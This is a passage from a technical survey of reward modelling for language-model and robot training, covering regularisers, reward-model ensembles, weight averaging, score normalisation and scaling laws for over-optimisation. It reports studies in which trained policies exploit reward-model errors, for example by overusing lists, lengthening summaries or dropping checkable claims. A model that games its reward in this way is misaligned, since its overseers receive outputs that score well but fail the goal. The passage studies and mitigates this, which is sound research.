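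The remaining regulariser was adversarial training. The method shifts the network's internal vector for the clip by a distance of 0.5 in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then also trains on the shifted vector at half the weight. A policy that follows the reward model's gradient is pushed towards similar small changes that raise its reward.

Twenty listeners rated 50 clips from each system on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

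| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the labelled clips | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| Trained on the ordinary reward model | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| Trained on the regularised reward model | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

The 0.20 gain in naturalness over the ordinary reward model is probably real, but the 0.13 gain in emotion could be chance. Listeners' judgements are better evidence than another reward model's scores, and they suggest that the regularised model had fewer faults for the policy to exploit. The ordinary reward model did only modest damage, though, since its policy sounded about as natural as the starting model.

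The researchers added the regularisers one at a time only when testing the classifier. On one Mandarin data set, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 72.8% with smoothing and to 82.3% with mixup as well, then fell to 81.7% with adversarial training. On another data set, adversarial training raised accuracy from 52.7% to 54.8%. It is unclear whether the ordinary reward model had also trained on the 10,000 clips. If it had not, the labels may account for part of the improvement. The listeners heard output only from the policy trained with all three regularisers, so the effect of each on the policy is unknown.

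## Combining several reward networks

Much of a reward network's behaviour depends on its random seed rather than on the training comparisons, so two networks with similar accuracy can make different errors. Averaging their scores should cancel some of those errors, and a large gap between their scores for the same output is a sign that at least one of them is wrong. Separately trained networks whose scores are combined are called an ensemble.

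### How much the networks disagree

To measure how much the seed matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each model five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

On Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models with 220 million parameters had an average accuracy of 65.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But when two of them each picked the best of the same 16 summaries, they agreed 70% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 45% of the time if they didn't, compared with 6% for random picks. Models with 3 billion parameters agreed 57% and 40% of the time, respectively.

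A reward model also overrates the outputs it selects. The 3-billion-parameter models gave a random summary an average score of 0.67 and the highest-scoring of 64 summaries an average of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave those selected summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Based on the scores from models with different pretraining, about a quarter of the apparent gain from best-of-n was error specific to the selecting model. The models disagreed even more when a policy was trained against one of them, especially with a weak KL penalty.

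How much an average can help depends on how similar the errors are. If every network's error has variance $s^2$ and any two networks' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average over $k$ networks has variance

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, three networks cut the variance by a third and five cut it by 40%, but no number of networks can cut it by more than half. With $\rho = 0.2$, five networks cut it by 64%. Making the networks more different can therefore help more than adding networks.

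### Normalising and combining the scores

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Train $k$ networks on the same comparisons with different seeds, or give each network its own resample of the comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.
2. Score a fixed set of outputs with each network. Subtract the network's mean score from all its scores and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Combine the normalised scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of each new output into one reward.

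Three common rules for the last step are

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar r - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The minimum and the variance penalty are conservative rules, because they lower the reward of an output on which the networks disagree. In this invented example, they choose a different output from the mean:

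| Output | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.5 | 1.70 | −0.5 | 0.48 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

The mean is higher for A because two networks rate it very highly. The minimum is higher for B, which all three networks rate as fairly good. The variance penalty also ranks B first here, but it would rank A first for any $\lambda$ below about 0.29. The conservative rules avoid a mistake if A is a strange output that networks 1 and 2 overrate, but they reject the better output if network 3 is wrong.

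Now suppose network 3 is not normalised and its scores are ten times as large, −5 for A and 8 for B. The means become 0.2 for A and 3.4 for B, so network 3 effectively decides the ranking and the ensemble favours B, even though the other two networks still rank A higher. Runs that differ only in their seed are unlikely to differ this much in scale, but networks trained with different learning rates or numbers of epochs can.

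The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, even when all the networks share that scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so $\lambda$ must be halved to keep the same ranking. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead, as Eisenstein and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

For text, normalising over the whole data set does not remove offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. If one network scores every answer to a certain prompt 10 lower than the others do, that network alone determines the minimum for that prompt. The variance is distorted too. Writing each score as $s_i + c_i$, where $c_i$ is network $i$'s offset for the prompt, gives

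$$\mathrm{Var}(s+c) = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(c) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,c)$$

Arbitrary offsets don't affect a ranking by mean score, since they add the same amount to every answer. But the covariance term differs between answers, so the offsets can change a ranking that includes it. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their preference models with the pair-sum penalty described earlier, at a weight of 0.01. Another option is to subtract each network's average score over several answers to the same prompt.

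### Ensembles on simulated preferences

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data. Each ensemble had five members with the same pretraining but different seeds for the new output layer and the data order. Every member trained on all the data because the researchers expected smaller samples to make the individual networks worse.

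With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n over up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. These percentages depend on where the gold score has its zero, so they aren't comparable with gains in other papers. Ensembles that used the minimum reward or a variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, with or without noisy labels, but those that used the mean reward did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.

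With PPO and no KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it, with no notable loss in the final gold score. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score significantly.

Scale could explain only a small part of that twentyfold difference. Averaging normalised scores narrows their spread, so the same $\beta$ has a stronger effect. With five networks whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, the spread falls to 0.77 of its original size, which is equivalent to raising $\beta$ by 30%.

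The mean is riskier because the policy can move towards outputs on which the networks disagree. When the policy trained on the mean with noisy labels, the variance between the networks' scores for its outputs grew about 2.5 times. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth member usually added little. Ensembles still helped at 1.3 billion parameters and with more training data. The main PPO results cover three policy seeds, but most other PPO comparisons use one. All the preferences are simulated.

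### Human preferences and pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, reported less favourable results. They used human preferences for two of their tasks, summaries and helpful dialogue, and compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share their pretraining and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, while each member of a pretraining ensemble starts from a different pretrained model.

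The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting model, according to a larger T5 reward model. The ensembles use the mean.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |

Pretraining ensembles gained at least roughly twice as much as fine-tuning ensembles. But five 220-million-parameter models, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, scored 7 points below a single 770-million-parameter model, and five 770-million-parameter models roughly matched one 3-billion-parameter model while using more memory. If a larger pretrained model is available and fits in memory, it is at least as good a choice as an ensemble for best-of-n on this task.

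PPO is a harder test of the reward models because it moves the policy much further from its starting point. The next table gives the evaluator's average score for the trained summarisation policies at two values of the KL coefficient, again with the mean.

| Size of each reward model | KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
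| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With 220-million-parameter reward models, weakening the KL penalty made every policy worse, so ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it. At 770 million parameters, the weaker penalty lowered the score with a single model and with the fine-tuning ensemble, but raised it with the pretraining ensemble. At 3 billion, both kinds of ensemble performed equally well and clearly beat the single model. With PPO, five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining also beat a single 3-billion-parameter model, so an ensemble is a better use of memory for PPO than for best-of-n.

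The aggregation rule mattered less in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues than in those of Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse. When the networks were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the conservative rules did slightly better only with the smallest models. Label noise may explain the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random and trained for five epochs, which gave each network many chances to memorise different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. A sensible default is therefore the mean for carefully trained networks and a conservative rule for networks that disagree a lot.

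The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and may share some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separately trained language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, they found more over-optimisation in the PPO policies. Ensembles were still significantly better than single models in PaLM 2's ratings.

Most people would find it hard to obtain several pretrained models that differ only in their seed, but Eisenstein and colleagues published all 15 of theirs. Reward models built on different families of language model would probably be at least as diverse, though Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test this.

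### Errors that every member shares

Suppose every network in an ensemble overrates answers that contain a list by the same amount $b$. For each of these answers, the mean, median and minimum of the networks' scores all rise by $b$, and the variance doesn't change. No rule that uses only the networks' scores can detect or remove the error.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors in pretraining ensembles of 770-million-parameter models. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. After PPO against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On Reddit summaries, the policy's outputs doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. In a third task, where the reward models judged only whether a summary was factually consistent with its source,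 the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into regions where all the networks extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training more networks on the same comparisons won't correct this, but adding new comparisons might, particularly pairs in which the better answer lacks the feature that the policy has started to overuse.

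### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the memory and computation of a single network whenever it scores an output. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the networks' weights, which produces a single reward model. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start from a language model that can already do the task. Train only a new output layer first, so that its random initial weights don't distort the hidden states.
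2. Fine-tune several copies on the same comparisons, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout rate. The copies can also start from different checkpoints of the same earlier fine-tuning run.
3. Average the final weights, position by position.

Training takes as much compute as training an ensemble of the same size, though someone who has searched over learning rates may already have suitable networks. Scoring takes no more compute than with one network.

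It is surprising that averaging the weights of reward networks works, because weight averaging normally ruins a neural network. For example, suppose a network takes a number $x$ as input and has two hidden units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. Its score is the first minus the second, which equals $x$. A second network computes the same function with the units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' weights position by position gives each hidden unit an input weight of zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

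Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can have their weights averaged because they stay close enough for corresponding units to keep the same role. Ramé and colleagues checked that the averaged reward model was at least as accurate as its members were on average. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights, so it doesn't suit the usual control networks. Pan averaged specialists trained on different domains, whereas the networks averaged here all learn the same task.

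Their theory also predicts that averaging weights filters out more noise than averaging scores. In a simplified two-layer model with very many members, if a share $p$ of the training runs learn a feature, averaging scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$. Averaging weights gives it $p^2$, because averaging scales the feature by $p$ in each layer. A feature that 20% of runs learn, such as a detail that helps memorise one wrong label, therefore keeps 0.2 of its weight in an ensemble but only 0.04 in the averaged network. A feature that every run learns keeps all of its weight under both methods, so neither removes an error that every member shares.

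To test this, Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels and combined two reward models. Averaging the models' weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging their scores. It was also slightly more accurate on summaries from new models, by less than one percentage point in the example they plot.

The policies differed much more. These experiments used Google's PaLM-XXS models as reward models for summarisation and a larger reward model as the gold standard. With reinforcement learning, the gold score eventually collapsed in every case, but averaging more networks raised its peak and delayed the collapse. Going from six networks to ten delayed the collapse further without raising the peak, perhaps because the four extra networks were less accurate. The best KL coefficient was lower for the averaged model than for a single one, so comparing the two at the same coefficient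 can understate the benefit of averaging.

In the main comparison, a policy trained on the averaged model won 79.4% of the time against a policy trained on a single reward model. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training pairs, so the win rate measures agreement with that labeller. The ordinary ensemble had only two members, to save computing resources, while the best averaged models combined six or ten networks. Averaging the weights of two networks did beat averaging their scores, but these experiments don't show how weight averaging compares with an ensemble of five or six.

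Because weight averaging requires a common starting point, it can't combine networks with different pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be more diverse. One could average the weights of networks that share pretraining and then average the scores of the resulting networks, but neither paper tests this.

### Sharing most of the network

Giving one network several output layers also reduces the computation an ensemble needs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model that has three linear output layers with three separate models of the same size. After 15 epochs of PPO, the two ensembles led to similar gold scores, and both did better than a single reward model. The shared network needed only one epoch of reward training, while each separate model trained for three.

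When the members of an ensemble differ only in their output layers, they all read the same hidden state, so a mistake in it affects all of them. Low-rank adapters allow more variety, since each member can also adjust the earlier layers. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes merging several expert sub-networks into one reward model, cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles of linear output layers. This is consistent with the earlier finding that ensembles with more diverse members do better.

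### Ensembles for control tasks

Reward networks for control tasks don't share pretrained layers, so a new seed changes every layer. They also take little compute to run. Five copies of the 2017 robot network would have about 28,000 weights in total, so approximating an ensemble is rarely necessary. Two approximations are still common, and both produce several scores from a single network.

If dropout is left on during scoring, each pass uses a different random mask, and the spread of the scores estimates the uncertainty. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compares this with a true ensemble. It uses the uncertainty to choose which pairs of clips to label next, not to lower the reward. If a share $p$ of the networks ranks the first clip higher, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$. It is 0.24 for a 3–2 split among five networks and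 zero when they all agree. This measure depends only on how each network ranks the two clips, so the scores don't need to be normalised.

The reward model was retrained after each round of labelling, and at the end a policy was trained on recorded data with the learned rewards. The table covers the five tasks selected because replacing all the rewards with zero or a constant clearly hurt the policy. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the real reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

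| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

The ensemble beat dropout on all five tasks and random choice on four. Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it beat random choice on all five, but their table shows that it did not on merging traffic. Dropout did worse than random choice on four tasks. One likely reason is that they applied it only to the last layer, so every pass shared the errors of the earlier layers. The experiments used error-free labels. The results are averages over three seeds and the table gives no spread, so the smaller differences may be noise.

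The other approximation uses a fixed set of masks instead of random ones. Each mask switches off a different part of the network, leaving a sub-network that acts as one member of the ensemble. Metz and colleagues used such sub-networks to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. They trained six reward models per task, each on a different kind of feedback, and compared a plain average of the six with one that weighted each model in inverse proportion to its uncertainty. If one model gives a step a score of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another gives it 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the plain average is 1 and the weighted average is 1.33.

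On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, policies trained on the combined reward matched those trained on the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a walking robot, they did no better than the average for single kinds, and sometimes did worse. Metz and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. Because the six models learned from different kinds of feedback, the experiment doesn't show how masked sub-networks would compare with an ordinary ensemble trained on comparisons alone.

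Normalisation has an additional purpose in control tasks. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that their reward networks gave different steps nearly the same reward, which makes it hard for a policy to tell good actions from bad ones. Normalising a single network's rewards spreads them out but magnifies its errors too. They therefore normalise each network first and then average, so that the errors partly cancel:

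$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{sd}(r_i)}$$

Their full method beat earlier ones on public benchmarks, but it also changes how the policy trains, so the result is only weak evidence of how much normalising helps on its own. Normalising requires no change to reward training and adds almost no overhead. Averaging narrows the spread again, so the combined reward needs one more rescaling if the policy's settings were chosen for a standard deviation of 1.

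## Training a policy on the learned reward

An error in a reward model harms the policy only if it changes the scores of outputs the policy produces, relative to one another or to the KL penalty. Adding a constant to every text's score, for example, has no effect. Policy training makes some other errors worse, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates.

### Scale and the KL coefficient

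The earlier result that doubling the scores acts like halving $\beta$ follows from one line of algebra. If the average score was $\bar r$ before doubling, the policy now maximises

$$2\bar r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\left(\bar r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor of 2 in front does not change which policy is best. The table shows the effect for a prompt with two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5 under the starting model.

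| Scores | $\beta$ | Best probability of the first output | KL divergence | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The last two rows show the same policy. The objective and its gradients are twice as large with the doubled scores, but Adam largely cancels that difference.

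If the reward model is wrong and people prefer the second output, the policy in the first row produces it 12% of the time, and the other two policies only 2% of the time.

If a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$ worked when the scores had a standard deviation of 1, the equivalent setting for a standard deviation of 3 is 0.15. Aouad and colleagues instead write $\beta$ for the reciprocal of the KL coefficient, so in their formulas doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

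### Offsets and episode length

Adding a constant to every learned score is harmless when each text gets a single score, unless the training code mixes fixed scores with the learned ones. For example, the code might assign −1 to any answer that never reaches the end-of-text marker. That is a harsh penalty if finished answers score around 5, but if they score around −8, the policy gets the most reward by leaving its answers unfinished.

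In control tasks the reward model scores every step, so a constant offset of $c$ adds $cT$ to the total reward of an episode of $T$ steps. Suppose a simulated robot can either walk steadily for 100 steps at 0.2 per step, or lunge forward at 0.5 per step and fall after 20 steps. Walking is better, with a total of 20 against 10. With an offset of −0.3, walking totals −10 and lunging totals 4, so the policy learns to lunge. Lunging has the higher total for any offset below −0.125.

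Clips of equal length do not determine the offset, so it depends on the random seed or on how the scores were normalised. Shifting the average reward to zero is an unsafe default, because a policy whose steps all score below average then gains by ending the episode early. Discounting later rewards weakens this effect but does not remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the offset adds $63c$ to the long episode and $18c$ to the short one.

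The simplest remedy is to make all episodes equally long, for instance by leaving the fallen robot on the ground and scoring the remaining steps too. Another is to collect some comparisons between clips of different lengths, because their margins depend on the offset.

### Normalising, whitening and clipping

Normalising the learned reward means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both measured once on a reference set of outputs, as for the members of an ensemble. This removes only the reward's overall offset and scale.

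For text, the standard deviation should be calculated from several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the answers to any one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, but the arbitrary offsets between prompts have a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation over the whole reference set is then 3.2. The policy learns from the differences between answers to the same prompt, and dividing by 3.2 shrinks their standard deviation to 0.32. This makes the KL penalty about three times as strong as intended, relative to the reward.

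Whitening recomputes the mean and standard deviation of the scores for every batch of the policy's outputs, so it discards information about whether the batch was better on average than the previous one. It also magnifies trivial differences, because scores of 2.02 and 1.98 become +1 and −1, just as scores of 3 and 1 do.

If the KL penalty is added after whitening, its strength also changes during training, because dividing the scores by a batch standard deviation $s$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. As the policy's answers become more similar, $s$ might fall from 2 to 0.5. The penalty would then be a quarter as strong, when the policy is probably far from its starting model. Subtracting the KL penalty first and whitening the result keeps the penalty in proportion to the scores.

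Clipping sets every score beyond a limit to that limit, so the policy gains nothing by raising a score past it. Clipping also discards the ranking of outputs beyond the limit. An overrated output still gets the highest reward available, so clipping slows exploitation but does not correct it.

The order of whitening and clipping matters too. In a batch of $n$ outputs, a single output can lie at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, however high its raw score. A limit of three standard deviations therefore never takes effect in batches of ten or fewer. With 32 outputs the limit can take effect, but only after the outlier has distorted the other rewards. If 31 outputs score between 0 and 1 and one scores 50, whitening shrinks a difference of 1 among the ordinary outputs to about 0.12. Clipping the raw scores first avoids this, provided the limit is high enough that ordinary outputs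 don't reach it as the policy improves.

### How the gold score rises and falls

None of these adjustments improves a reward model's ranking, so the policy can still over-optimise. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how this depends on the distance from the starting model, in the gold-model experiments described earlier. They measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score $R$, measured from the starting policy's average:

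$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and their values differ between the two methods.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ with value $a^2/4b$, and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

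With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. Halving $b$ doubles the height of the peak and moves it to a KL divergence of 25. Reaching that peak would take about 200 billion samples, so in practice nobody would see the decline after it.

The best-of-n curve is unusually well supported. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they tested it with 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning curve can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the score that the proxy itself assigns.

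They also explain why ordinary noise can't account for the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Outputs whose proxy score is $x$ above average then have a gold score that is above average by

$$x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, each extra point of proxy score raises the gold score by two thirds of a point on average. Selecting outputs by proxy score then improves the gold score by less than the proxy score, but stricter selection never makes the outputs worse on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data, where the relation between the proxy and gold scores no longer holds.

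### Size, data and the KL penalty in the same experiments

With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, a single value of $a$ fitted the reinforcement learning runs at every reward-model size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore made the decline later and gentler without speeding up the early gains.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Above that threshold, more data helped all of them, and the larger models generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues caution that other internal findings contradicted the result that the threshold is the same for larger models. Training for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, but using four times as much data improved it substantially. The threshold is specific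 to this setting, since 700 comparisons were enough for simulated robots in 2017.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about as large for each. In this experiment, a small reward model was therefore no easier for the larger policy to exploit, although two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

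Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a safe KL limit for one method cannot be used to set the limit for the other. The two methods' gold scores were more similar at equal proxy scores than at equal KL divergence, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score the policy reached at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty prevented over-optimisation in ensembles, which is compatible with this result because early stopping helps whenever a run would otherwise continue past its peak. But Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

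### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning curve on methods such as DPO, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a score that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but they do not show which formula is right. The paper also found that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length.

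Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. After $M$ comparisons, a share $p$ of which is relevant to a given prompt, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

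The bound combines two limits. First, if the starting model is independent of the scores, the policy's KL divergence from it limits how much the policy can gain. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the policy can at best pick the best of the relevant ones, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

With 1,000 relevant comparisons, the second limit applies once the KL divergence reaches 7.6, and increasing the divergence further cannot raise the bound. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by only about 0.7.

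In their experiments, the best gold score over all values of $n$ closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000. On that curve, about half of the gain over this range is reached by 10,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the square root is uncertain for that model. The number of prompts also rose with $M$, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. They did not train a policy, so it is still unknown whether reinforcement learning follows the same curve.

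### Accurate reward models that train a policy slowly

Training for too long risks over-optimisation. A reward model can also fail by barely changing the policy, even if it ranks every pair correctly.

If a policy produces each of two outputs with probability 0.5, and their scores differ by a margin $m$, the gradient of the average score with respect to the policy's preference for the first output is $0.25m$. A reward model with a margin of 0.01 ranks the pair as accurately as one with a margin of 1, but gives the policy a gradient a hundred times smaller. The gradient is also small if the policy produces the better output only once in a thousand samples, because almost every sample gets the same score.

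Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance, the variance of the scores over the starting policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

This holds for both the reward model's score and the gold reward. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof has to rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly. Razin and colleagues do this by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

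A reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can therefore make training arbitrarily slow if it gives all the likely answers nearly equal scores. A model that gets almost every ranking wrong can train the policy much faster, provided it gives one good answer a far higher score than the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because the variance of the rewards depends on which answers the policy tends to produce. Razin and colleagues prove the last two results for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. None of this applies to best-of-n, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

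In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B policies with RLOO, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The learned reward models started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter model and differed in how many of their training pairs came from the starting policy. Another reward function compressed the differences between the gold scores but kept their ranking. They normalised all the scores to the same scale, which would have undone a simple division, so the compression can't have been one.

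| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate learned models. During the first couple of epochs, training on one learned model worked better than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

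After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score, while accuracy on other models' answers had a correlation of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward functions, including one designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative sign partly results from the design. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't mean accuracy is harmful.

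A second experiment shows the risk of relying on variance alone. Of four public reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the best gold scores. The best reward model differed between policies.

### What this means for methods that shrink scores

If a regulariser only divides all the scores by a constant, multiplying them by that constant reverses the effect. Dividing $\beta$ by the same constant also works, since Adam largely corrects for the smaller gradients. The risk is uneven shrinkage, in which the scores of the policy's typical answers move closer together relative to the other scores.

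Label smoothing could flatten useful differences between scores, because it gives clear and marginal preferences the same target margin. A penalty on squared scores may also flatten them, but it may remove a few extreme scores that inflate the standard deviation, which would leave ordinary answers further apart after normalising. A conservative ensemble rule lowers the reward of disputed answers, which may narrow or widen the spread. None of these effects has a fixed direction, so it is better to measure them.

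To measure how much the reward varies between answers to the same prompt, one can sample about ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting policy and compute the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt. Scores from different reward models must first be put on a common scale, using a separate reference set. If regularisation has greatly reduced the spread without raising accuracy on the same answers, the policy will probably learn more slowly.

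Hong and colleagues' policy runs with the sum-to-zero penalty showed that a smaller rise in the training score is not in itself a bad sign.

### PPO on models of 70 to 410 million parameters

The smallest language models have their own practical problems. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on each of three kinds of text (children's stories, news articles and encyclopaedia text), giving fifteen configurations with nearly the same settings. Each reward model started from the fine-tuned policy, with a new output layer and low-rank adapters.

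They report three ways in which PPO failed:

- In some versions of the software, the adapters were silently frozen when PPO began. The program generated text and computed losses, but the policy never changed. Merging the trained adapter into the model's weights and attaching a new one fixed this.
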